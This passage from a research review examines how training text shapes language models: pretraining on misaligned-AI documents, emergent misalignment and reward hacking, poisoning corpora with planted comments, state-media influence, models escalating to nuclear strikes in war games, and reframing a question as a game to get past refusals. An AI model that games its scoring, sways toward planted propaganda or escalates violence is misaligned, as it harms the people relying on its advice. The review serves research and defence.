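| Aligned AI added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 20% |

Adding documents about aligned AI had by far the clearest effect. It cut the misalignment rate from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents. Post-training reduced the difference between the model trained with these documents and the ordinary one from 36 percentage points to 29.

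The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model that read about misaligned AI throughout chose it 51% of the time. Both rates are close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two options, so they may reflect poor understanding as much as bad intentions. The ordinary model also favored one answer position more than the other models did, which pulls a score toward 50% and may explain part of its gap with the filtered model. Bad examples in midtraining had a stronger effect. The model trained on them chose the misaligned option 67% of the time, well above chance, and still chose it more often than the ordinary model did after post-training.

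Bad examples in the training data don't reliably produce a worse assistant. In one result, the model whose training data included text about misaligned AI throughout behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model, at 27% against 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target, but they don't establish this.

Models given the documents only in midtraining read about 500 million tokens of them, less than a tenth of what models given them throughout training read, yet their base models shifted more. If accounts that glorify violence have a similar effect, a batch of them in midtraining could do more damage than the same texts spread through pretraining.

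The study has other limits. Its multiple-choice questions show which action a model predicts or prefers, but the model might act differently in a long task with real tools. The synthetic documents closely resembled the test scenarios, though not every question had a match. Fictional stories about kind and reliable AI characters were much less effective than these targeted documents. Each condition had only one training run, so some differences could be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 45% to 9%.

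### Why text about human violence may act differently

The synthetic documents in this experiment mostly described what AI systems did and why. The experiment varied how the systems behaved but didn't separately vary whether the documents praised them. It therefore shows that a model can learn from descriptions what an AI is expected to do, but not that a model learns to admire what a writer admires.

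The link between the text and the test was also unusually direct, because the documents described AI systems and the prompt identified the model as one. A question to a chatbot about a bombing doesn't normally cast the model as the bomber. A human extremist's manifesto also contains little about how an AI assistant behaves, so a model is probably less likely to carry the writer's attitude into its answers. By the same logic, a novel in which an AI launches an attack, or a news report about an AI agent that breaks into a company's network, might affect an assistant's conduct more than such a manifesto would.

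The synthetic documents' share of the training text was also roughly twenty times the estimated share of extremist or hateful documents in Dolma, although one figure counts tokens and the other counts documents. Ordinary training data contains much more news and history than extremist text about the same events.

Post-training may also be more effective against approval of violence absorbed from manifestos than against the attitudes Tice and colleagues tested. Their safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while their test questions were about deception and power-seeking. They think this mismatch explains why post-training sometimes made their best models slightly worse. Praise for terrorism is much closer to what ordinary safety training covers.

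These are reasons to expect a weaker effect from glorifying text, not measurements of it. One of the smaller experiments suggests that the effect isn't confined to characters labelled as AI. The researchers wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with a made-up label for a name, and told the model that it was that being. It chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model did. But this model was also trained on the filtered corpus, which lowers the rate by itself, so the stories may account for only part of the reduction.

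### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a finished assistant on code with security flaws, and it then behaved harmfully on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on unsafe examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Tice and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who later found the same effect in realistic post-training when models learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored.

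Fine-tuning on insecure code differs from pretraining on security texts, so its effects don't imply that a model will turn malicious if it reads enough about hacking. The fine-tuning examples are nearly all of one kind and show the assistant handing over bad code, so each adjustment changes how the assistant behaves. In a pretraining corpus, an article about a software vulnerability is written by someone other than the assistant. It usually says that the code is flawed, often explains how to fix it, and appears among billions of documents on other subjects.

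Context appears to matter even in fine-tuning. In inoculation prompting, researchers add an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asks for the bad behavior. When they remove the instruction after training, the model misbehaves less than if it had trained on the same examples without it. A likely explanation is that the model learns to associate the behavior with the instruction and so doesn't adopt it as a general habit. Security advisories and court reports may provide similar context in a corpus, since they identify an attack as an attack. A collection of working exploits with no explanation would be closer to the examples without the instruction and therefore riskier, especially if a developer used it late in training.

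Good examples in pretraining don't seem to protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a narrow set of bad examples and found that pretraining on text about aligned AI didn't prevent the effect. A developer who curates the pretraining corpus carefully could still misalign the model by fine-tuning it on such examples.

### Imitation, characters and association

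Three explanations could account for these results, and they make different predictions about glorifying text.

The simplest explanation is that a model imitates whatever is most common in similar contexts. This fits GPT-3's neutral answers about QAnon, if most of its training text on the subject was reporting. It can also explain why 1% of the tokens had such a large effect in the alignment experiment, because text about AI systems facing high-stakes choices is rare on the web and the new documents may have outnumbered it. If imitation is the only mechanism, a few million extremist texts should have little influence on answers to ordinary questions, but more on answers about obscure subjects that only extremists write about.

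Another explanation, in line with Anthropic's persona selection model, is that the context selects one of the many characters a model has learned. This would explain why GPT-3 started answering like a QAnon believer after only three examples. It also implies that text glorifying conflict mainly adds to the characters a user can call up. Emergent misalignment could have a similar explanation. Someone who quietly supplies insecure code is probably malicious in other ways, so training on such code shifts the assistant toward a malicious character. On this view, the main danger is that something in post-training or the conversation selects an extremist character.

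The most worrying possibility is general association, where reading about one kind of bad conduct makes a model behave worse in general. Emergent misalignment looks like this, but the pretraining evidence is mostly against it. Tice and colleagues gave their base models a personality test that included questions about revenge, such as whether to destroy a rival's business. The model with the lowest scores for manipulative, narcissistic and psychopathic answers had been trained on filtered web text plus millions of documents about misaligned AI. The models differed little on broader traits such as agreeableness. At least by this measure, reading about misaligned AI had not made the model generally malicious.

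Imitation and character selection are hard to tell apart, since a character is partly a set of text patterns that tend to occur together. For human violence, the evidence favors some combination of the two over general association, but it is indirect. The chatbot tests compare products whose training data differ in unknown ways, and the alignment experiment varied only text about AI. An experiment that varied the share of text from the forum 4chan provides more direct evidence, but it measured toxic language, not support for attacks.

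A direct test would train several otherwise identical models on corpora with different amounts of violence-glorifying text, and compare their responses before and after post-training. Full pretraining takes a lot of computing (about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for each run in the alignment experiment), but the midtraining results suggest that the test could start from an existing base model and vary only the last stage. It should include neutral questions about past attacks as well as openings of manifestos for the models to continue. The models would have taken on the text's attitude to violence if more of it also changed their answers to the neutral questions, such as what they told a schoolchild about Guy Fawkes. If it changed only how they continued the manifestos, they would have learned to imitate extremists more convincingly.

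## Whose account of wars and revolutions do models repeat?

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) quotes two state media accounts of the same events of 2014. Russian state media report in English that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media report that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Both accounts are descriptive, and a filter for violent or extremist text would remove neither, but a model that repeats either one is repeating one side's account of a war.

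Accounts of revolutions are even harder to classify. The people a government calls terrorists may call themselves liberators, and if they win, schoolbooks usually adopt their term. It's difficult to define a "harmful" account of an uprising without first deciding whose violence was justified, so the evidence in this area is mostly about viewpoint.

### State media in training corpora

Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for pages from news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries. In English, these pages made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of each web crawl. Outlets whose content a government controls supplied 39% of these English pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, supplied the rest.

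Two things seem to have caused this. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. Then, from late 2024, independent outlets began to block web crawlers, and the number of their pages fell several-fold. A broadcaster may have good reasons to block crawlers, but when it does, a larger share of the remaining state-funded news comes from governments that want machines to read it.

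Li and colleagues got the 93% figure by applying 2025 ratings of editorial control to every year. In 2025, the ratings database changed its label for the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from "independent" to "controlled". With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

State media are much more prominent in some smaller languages.

| Language | Share of all web pages that come from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
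|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

These figures don't show which government's version is more common. For example, Radio Free Asia and China's official outlets both count as controlled, though they give very different accounts of how China treats the Uyghurs.

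Chinese state media make up only 0.2% of Chinese pages by this count. Waight, Yang and colleagues found a higher share in CulturaX, another multilingual corpus. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, the companion page to their 2026 article in *Nature*, they report that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of those in Chinese, shared runs of five words with Chinese state-coordinated news. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%.

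The two teams used different corpora, but their counting methods probably explain much of the gap. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text wherever it appeared. According to Princeton SPIA (2026), the team found the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment". A developer who blocked every official Chinese news site would therefore miss many copies.

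### Does the balance of accounts change a model's answers?

To test this, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese state-coordinated media. They then asked the original and retrained models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons when prompted in Chinese. If the documents had made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

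This is the clearest evidence that the balance of accounts in training text affects a model's viewpoint, because the researchers changed the text and observed the result. The experiment probably overstates the effect the same 6,400 documents would have in an ordinary corpus. The model was trained on them last and in concentrated form, much as it would be in midtraining, whereas in pretraining they would be mixed with billions of others. The questions were also about Chinese politics in general. Accounts of a war might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

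Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so the team looked for traces of state media in their output. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models produced the second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. The team also asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in, and rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favorable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. Similar gaps appeared for Russia and North Korea.

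Finally, the team compared 37 countries that each have one dominant language. Where the press is less free, models gave answers more favorable to the government in the local language than in English, but where it is free, the answers differed little. The result is only a correlation, and other things vary with language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's home region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules all at once. But asking one model in two languages keeps the developer the same, and together with the Llama experiment, this comparison makes training text a likely cause.

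### Planted text

A government could also try to plant its version of events on websites it doesn't own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text left in public comment sections would end up in a training corpus. They simulated the process and posted nothing on real sites.

The team estimated that about 0.13% of web pages, or roughly one in 770, have comments that survive processing into training data. Only 3.4% of pages had comment sections. Of the comments on those pages, 72% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived cleaning. Any single comment is unlikely to survive, but the web is very large. For comparison, Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus whose cleaning rules the team used, is about half of that 0.13%.

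Text in the training corpus can have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on web text with planted passages favoring one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favored company by 19 percentage points. After post-training, which didn't mention the companies, the gain was only 2.6 points. More of the effect remained in the smallest model (7.4 of 18.6 points).

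It's unclear how far this carries over to war. Ordinary post-training may also weaken planted political claims, and claims planted about a well-known war would compete with a huge existing literature. An obscure clash in a language with little web text would be a much easier target. But post-training doesn't remove every such influence, since the finished commercial models that Waight and colleagues tested still answered differently in Chinese and English.

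### The same war in different languages

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked an older model, GPT-3.5, how many people were killed in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They took the strikes from a database of conflict events and asked about each one 50 times in each side's language. The model's estimates averaged 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

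The model also denied that a strike had happened, or described a different event, much more often in the attacker's language. It did so 50 times in Hebrew and 7 in Arabic, and 52 times in Turkish and never in Kurdish. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, it often brought up 13 Turks whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave. When it was asked more generally what had happened in the Israeli strikes, its Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as its Hebrew answers, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

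Steinert and Kazenwadel found that Arabic news reports gave about the same death tolls as the conflict database, while the model's Arabic figures were much higher than either, so the evidence doesn't suggest that the model copied exaggerated figures from the Arabic press. They think the model confused obscure strikes with deadlier, more famous ones, which the victims' press covers heavily. In Turkish, the problem was a lack of coverage, and they could find a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. A model can therefore absorb one side's viewpoint because that side's press leaves things out, even if its training data contains no false statements.

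A small check on GPT-4 showed the same tendency. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is a much broader study of newer models, covering GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages. The models rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, such as that NATO's expansion (pro-Russian) or Russia's expansionism (pro-Ukrainian) bears substantial responsibility for it. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a score from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

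The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin, with lower scores being more pro-Ukrainian. Chupilkin then matched languages to countries and found that countries whose languages had more pro-Ukrainian scores tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 between scores and aid, across 41 donors). They also tended to vote for Ukraine more often at the United Nations, though this correlation was weaker (0.38 between scores and non-support, across 183 countries).

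Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but didn't trace any. Poor comprehension may also explain part of the pattern. A model that barely understands a language may give lukewarm ratings to everything, which pulls the score towards zero and makes the model look more pro-Russian. The language with the score closest to zero was Sango, from the Central African Republic, which has very little text online. But poor comprehension can't explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since models handle Russian well.

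Sources that aim for neutrality also differ by language. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) compared how 20 language editions of Wikipedia describe the parties to 158 wars since 1900. The editions described other people's wars very similarly but differed on wars their own communities had fought, though not always in their own side's favor. Model answers about history show a similar pattern. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) reports near-perfect agreement between languages on Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania. On the population history of Transylvania, which Hungary and Romania have long disputed, answers in Hungarian matched the overall consensus only 38% of the time.

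Adapting a model to a country's culture may not overcome the influence of language, and a model's national label is evidently a poor guide to its viewpoint. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's open-weight Gemma 3 and three versions of it that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. They asked each model about ten disputed wartime narratives, including denial of the killings at Bucha. When asked in Russian, a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly.

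### What a user supplies

Chatbots increasingly look things up before answering, so their answers depend on the documents they find as well as their training. Li and colleagues gave four older models state-media articles to consult on 251 disputed territories. When the question was in one country's language and the articles came from that country's outlets, the answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was largest when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Pooling articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages.

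But the pooled articles also led to the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the study uses as its measure of factual accuracy. That measure is debatable for a disputed border, because a model that moves away from Wikipedia might be picking up propaganda or reflecting a real disagreement that the reference answer leaves out.

Giving equal weight to both sides can also be a mistake. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tests how models respond when a user presses for "both sides" of a documented atrocity. In one test, the user asks Grok 4 to remove the word "genocide" from the opening of a summary about Srebrenica and present the matter as an open question. The five most affected model configurations failed 87% to 100% of the time under such pressure, while most configurations failed 13% to 20% of the time without it. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which covers 500 contested events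 from 45 countries and regions, also found that models do badly when a prompt explicitly asks for a revisionist version.

Individual words can also affect a model's classifications. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), a study of West Africa, found that wording casting doubt on an armed actor's legitimacy changed the classification made by Olmo, an open model, in 15 of 40 tests. Such wording never changed the classification made by AfroConfliBERT, a specialized model.

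The language, the sources and the wording of a question help determine which version of an event a model gives, as with GPT-3's answers about QAnon. A developer therefore can't settle a model's viewpoint just by adjusting the training corpus. The corpus still matters, because a model can only repeat versions it has access to.

### Do models escalate because of what they have read?

Much of the written record of war is about how wars start and grow. If models learn from it that crises lead to attacks, they might recommend attacks. Researchers study this by having models play national leaders in invented crises. These tests measure models' tendency to recommend attacks more than whose account of a war they repeat.

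An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even with no conflict at the start. People in comparable exercises tend to be more cautious. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, but GPT-4-Base, a version without post-training, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time.

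Newer models still escalate in war games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game randomly made its chosen move more extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a token gesture to complete surrender.

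Several authors suspect that the training text makes models favour escalation. Rivera and colleagues offer the untested hypothesis that scholars of international relations write more about escalation than about de-escalation. An article for Carnegie Council (2024) calls biases in the training data the most likely source, naming both academic books and text-based role-playing games. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China, and says that this reflects the training data. The underlying study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Garcia, Woo and colleagues, 2025), put 400 expert-written scenarios to seven models. That design can reveal differences in advice but not their cause. None of these studies trained models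 on different text and compared the results, so the training text is still only a suspected cause.

Some findings limit how much the training data could explain. GPT-4-Base regularly used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4, which presumably had the same pretraining, never did, so post-training can override much of what a model learns from the corpus. In Payne's experiments, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its training was the same in both, so the situation must have made the difference. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) also found that two simple changes on the user's side greatly reduced escalation.

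The models may also have been trying to win. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons, a launch wins outright, and the other side can't retaliate. Several models refused to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A launch in such a game is weak evidence of what the model would advise a real government.

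That study does help with the question of training text, because the first nine rounds are fixed and the model decides only the last, so only the language of the prompt varies. The second half of the title, "Try Asking It in Japanese", suggests that models were more cautious in Japanese. They may have learned this caution from Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, much of which is about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But models may also reason less well in some languages, or have had different safety training in them. To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one base model further on either histories of escalation or histories of crises that ended in compromise, and then run the same game.

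### Who decides what to remove?

China has the most explicit rules on the politics of AI output. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) summarizes the measures on generative AI that the country's internet regulator issued in 2023. Under these measures, output must reflect "socialist core values" and must not incite "subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system" or harm the nation's image.

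These rules govern output, but they also affect training. Citing press reports, Ball and Hackemann describe Chinese companies filtering "problematic" information out of their data and compiling lists of banned keywords. The regulator reportedly also makes each company prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that its model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has been building a "mainstream values corpus" for companies to train on. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes these restrictions, which a government orders, from the biases that models elsewhere mostly pick up from society.

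Ball and Hackemann argue, with China as their main example, that the methods that make models safe (filtering data, training refusals and screening output) work equally well for any purpose. A technique that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing the 1989 massacre near Tiananmen Square, a topic Chinese chatbots already refuse to discuss. Whoever controls the model chooses what to block, and every improvement in the technique helps censors too. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. They want safety research to continue, with outside audits, competition between many models, and researchers who think about how others might use their work.

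Ball and Hackemann also consider two replies. The first is that governments don't need these methods because they can just ban a model. This seems weak, because a ban is visible and stops at the border. A filtered model looks complete to its users, and if its weights are open, it has the same gaps in every country where people download it. The second reply is that courts and constitutions protect citizens of democracies. These protections work better against governments than against companies, and Ball and Hackemann note that American free-speech law might even protect a company that slants its own model.

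The findings on state media suggest a better reply to the objection that filtering tools can also be used to censor. Governments have already shaped what there is to collect, so even an unfiltered corpus is a censored one. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by Waight's team in Good Authority, makes this point when it describes training data as the product of political institutions. If developers gave up filtering for fear of censorship, they would leave the choice of material to whichever governments control their press most tightly. Finding and discounting hundreds of copies of one official article takes much the same tools that a censor would use. The objection still stands, but using the tools less wouldn't necessarily make models freer from censorship.

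### A pamphlet that won

Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* is a good test case for separating harmful accounts of conflict from benign ones. Paine published it in Philadelphia in January 1776, when American colonists were already fighting British troops. He attacked monarchy, called for independence, and told readers that the time for debate was over and that arms would decide the contest. The British government saw the pamphlet as incitement to rebellion, while American students now read it in class.

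Paine's pamphlet was a rebel text in 1776 and is a classroom text now, but its words haven't changed, so a classifier that judged only the words would have to treat it the same way in both settings. A filter for calls to overthrow a government by force would remove it. A model trained on the filtered data would still learn what Paine argued, because histories describe it at length, but it would learn about the Revolution mainly from people who wrote after it was over. Ball and Hackemann's worry holds up here, because the same filter would work just as well on a pamphlet against a government in power today.

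An exemption for educational material, like the one in the European Union's regulation on terrorist content, would keep Paine's *Common Sense* in the training data. It would be much less likely to protect a pamphlet by revolutionaries who lost or are still fighting, because few schools teach those. The exemption therefore tends to favor revolutions that succeeded. Legal safeguards have a similar gap. An American court would certainly protect a publisher of *Common Sense*, but no court routinely reviews what a company leaves out of its training data.

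A filter that removed only detailed instructions for carrying out attacks would avoid most of the difficulty, because the developer wouldn't have to decide whose cause was just. It would leave *Common Sense* and its modern counterparts in the corpus, since Paine gives reasons for rebelling but no such instructions.

Some texts combine political argument with instructions for violence. Carlos Marighella's *Minimanual of the Urban Guerrilla* (1969) makes the case for armed struggle against Brazil's military dictatorship and explains how to wage it. Historians of the dictatorship need the argument, but an attacker could use the instructions. Deleting only the instructional passages would keep Marighella's side of the story, which would be lost if the whole document were deleted.

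## How is a harmful document told from a benign one?

To delete the instructional passages of Marighella's *Minimanual* and keep the rest, a developer needs a program that can distinguish the two and uses little enough compute to run on billions of other documents. The most accurate programs also use the most compute, so developers mostly run simpler ones on the whole corpus and use the most accurate ones sparingly.

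### Four kinds of filter

The filter that takes the least computation is a word list. A program deletes any text that contains a listed word, or more than a set number of them. The developers of C4 deleted every page that contained any word from a list made up largely of sexual terms. *What Are They Filtering Out?* tested that list and a list of slurs on sentences from Common Crawl. The slur list's five most frequent matches included "married to" and "slave", a word that any history of a slave revolt has to use. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found that "bitch" always meant a dog or other animal in one collection of old newspapers. Tice and colleagues used a word list to remove text about AI and deliberately accepted many false alarms to miss very little. They consider this approach unsuitable for production models.

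A small text classifier learns from texts that developers have labelled harmful or harmless. It learns a weight for each word or pair of adjacent words, so it can treat "kill time" differently from "kill him", but it ignores nearly everything else about word order.

A more advanced method is to fine-tune a language model, usually a small one, on labelled examples. The model processes whole passages, so it can learn that a sentence in quotation marks may not express the writer's own view. Mendu and colleagues built one with 149 million parameters.

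The most expensive option is to prompt a large model with a written policy and have it classify each document, as Nikolaev and Mattheis did with their definitions of extremism. This requires no labelled examples, and the developer can change the policy by rewriting the prompt.

*Common Corpus* (2025) reports that Celadon, a small classifier that Arnett's team built for old documents, processed 100,000 samples in 5 minutes. A prompted model with 8 billion parameters took 3.4 hours and was about equally accurate. At those speeds, a single pass over the 97 billion documents in Reflection's crawl would take about 9 years of machine time with Celadon and about 376 years with the larger model. Developers can finish sooner by splitting the work among many machines, but they still pay for the same total machine time.

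One way to save money is to have a large model label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels. Wettig and colleagues did this to sort web pages, using 80,000 labels from a model with 405 billion parameters and a million from a cheaper one. But the small classifier also learns the large model's mistakes. Some of the false alarms that Mendu and colleagues' small classifier raised on news reports, for example, came from the prompted model that had labelled its training pages. Another way is to run a cheap filter first and a better one only on whatever it flags, as in the biology study that used a word list to choose documents for its classifier.

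### Why an accurate filter can delete mostly harmless text

A filter's recall is the share of harmful documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Most classifiers give each document a score, and the developer deletes those that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18.

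Precision also depends on how common harmful documents are. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 documents are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 950 harmful documents and 9,990 benign ones, so only about 9% of the flagged documents are harmful. The table applies the same classifier to a million documents with different shares of harmful text.

| Harmful share | Harmful documents flagged | Benign documents flagged | Precision | F1 |
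|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% | 0.97 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 0.05% | 475 | 9,995 | 5% | 0.09 |

Researchers often test classifiers on sets with about as many harmful texts as harmless ones, as in the top row. The bottom row uses the estimated share of extremist and hateful documents in Dolma, one in 2,000. If a classifier with an F1 of 0.97 on a balanced test set were run on a real corpus, about 19 of every 20 documents it deleted could be harmless. Even if one document in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would have to cut its false alarms by about 90% for half of its deletions to be correct.

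Current models are also less precise when harmful posts are rarer. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared several models' classifications of posts from the social network Bluesky with labels assigned by hand. Gemini 3.5's precision was 0.88 on a set of posts that Bluesky's own system had already flagged, 83.7% of which were harmful, but 0.55 on a random sample, 2.7% of which were harmful. GPT-5.6's precision fell from 0.87 to 0.31.

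Precision fell on the random sample because it had 36 benign posts for every harmful one, not because the models flagged benign posts more readily. The published figures imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the benign posts in the first set, which were mostly borderline, but only about 1.5% of those in the random sample. These figures are rough because the random sample contained only 27 harmful posts. The labels cover things like pornography, insults and threats, not weapons or extremist propaganda.

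Low precision can matter even to a developer with plenty of text, because a filter's mistakes cluster on text that resembles its target. Losing a random 1% of the benign documents would do little harm. Mendu and colleagues estimate that a million pages of FineWeb include about 35,000 that discuss hate or violence without promoting it. If all 9,990 false alarms fell on such pages, the filter would delete more than a quarter of them.

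### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

The best-documented comparison of filters comes from Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a pretraining corpus. They compared six methods:

- a list of names associated with such weapons, which scored a document by how densely the names occurred;
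- a small text classifier based on pairs of words;
- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content;
- two versions of a "canary" method, which flags a document if a model specialized in weapons text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does.

The prompted classifier and the canary methods all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made them much more expensive than the others.

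Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of weapons knowledge. The ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general academic exam. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned model at 0.94.

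They then used the classifiers to filter a corpus and trained models from scratch on the result. The prompted classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on every document, so they ran the fine-tuned classifier on the whole corpus and tried the prompted one as a second step. With that second step, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. The fine-tuned classifier worked better alone, and adding the list of names to it didn't consistently help.

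Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt but learnable from examples. The test set was probably also too easy. Every text in it was an answer to an exam question, so a classifier never had to distinguish instructions for making a nerve agent from a newspaper report about a nerve agent. A lead of 0.02 on this test is weak evidence about which classifier will do better on web documents.

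With the threshold set at 0.939, filtering reduced the trained model's accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction relative to chance. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and filtering cut the model's score above that level from 8.7 points to 5.8. The drop is probably real, because the margins of 0.4 points on each score don't overlap.

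But the drop is small because the model had little of this knowledge to begin with. Assuming it guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, it could answer about 12% of the questions without filtering and 8% with it. A larger model would have more knowledge to lose, and this experiment can't show whether a filter would remove the same proportion of it.

Filtering caused no significant loss in prose, code, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology, and the results for mathematics were noisy. Chen and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with others, so both models trained on the same number of documents. They also read some of the flagged documents and found they matched what they wanted to remove, but they give no error rate. None of their tests covered the history of weapons or of attacks with them, where a loss of descriptive accounts would be most likely to show.

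### News, history and quotation

Text about violence is unusually hard to classify. Mendu and colleagues' prompted model had an F1 of 0.88 for sexual content and 0.67 for hate and violence. Their small classifier, tested against the prompted model's labels, scored 0.91 and 0.51 on the same two categories. For hate and violence, 41% of its flags were wrong and it missed more than half of the harmful pages. Both test sets contained a much higher share of harmful pages than the web does, so a larger share of flags would probably be wrong on a raw corpus.

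Encyclopedia articles can also set off a filter. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran 3,121 Wikipedia pages through a text-screening tool that OpenAI offers developers. The tool flagged 2.4% of them, so as a filter it would leave most of Wikipedia in place. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the flags. The flagged pages included one on human rights violations in Turkmenistan and one that described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Peasant rebellion in China was among the most frequently flagged topics. OpenAI says in its description of the tool that neutral depictions of violence in context are acceptable.

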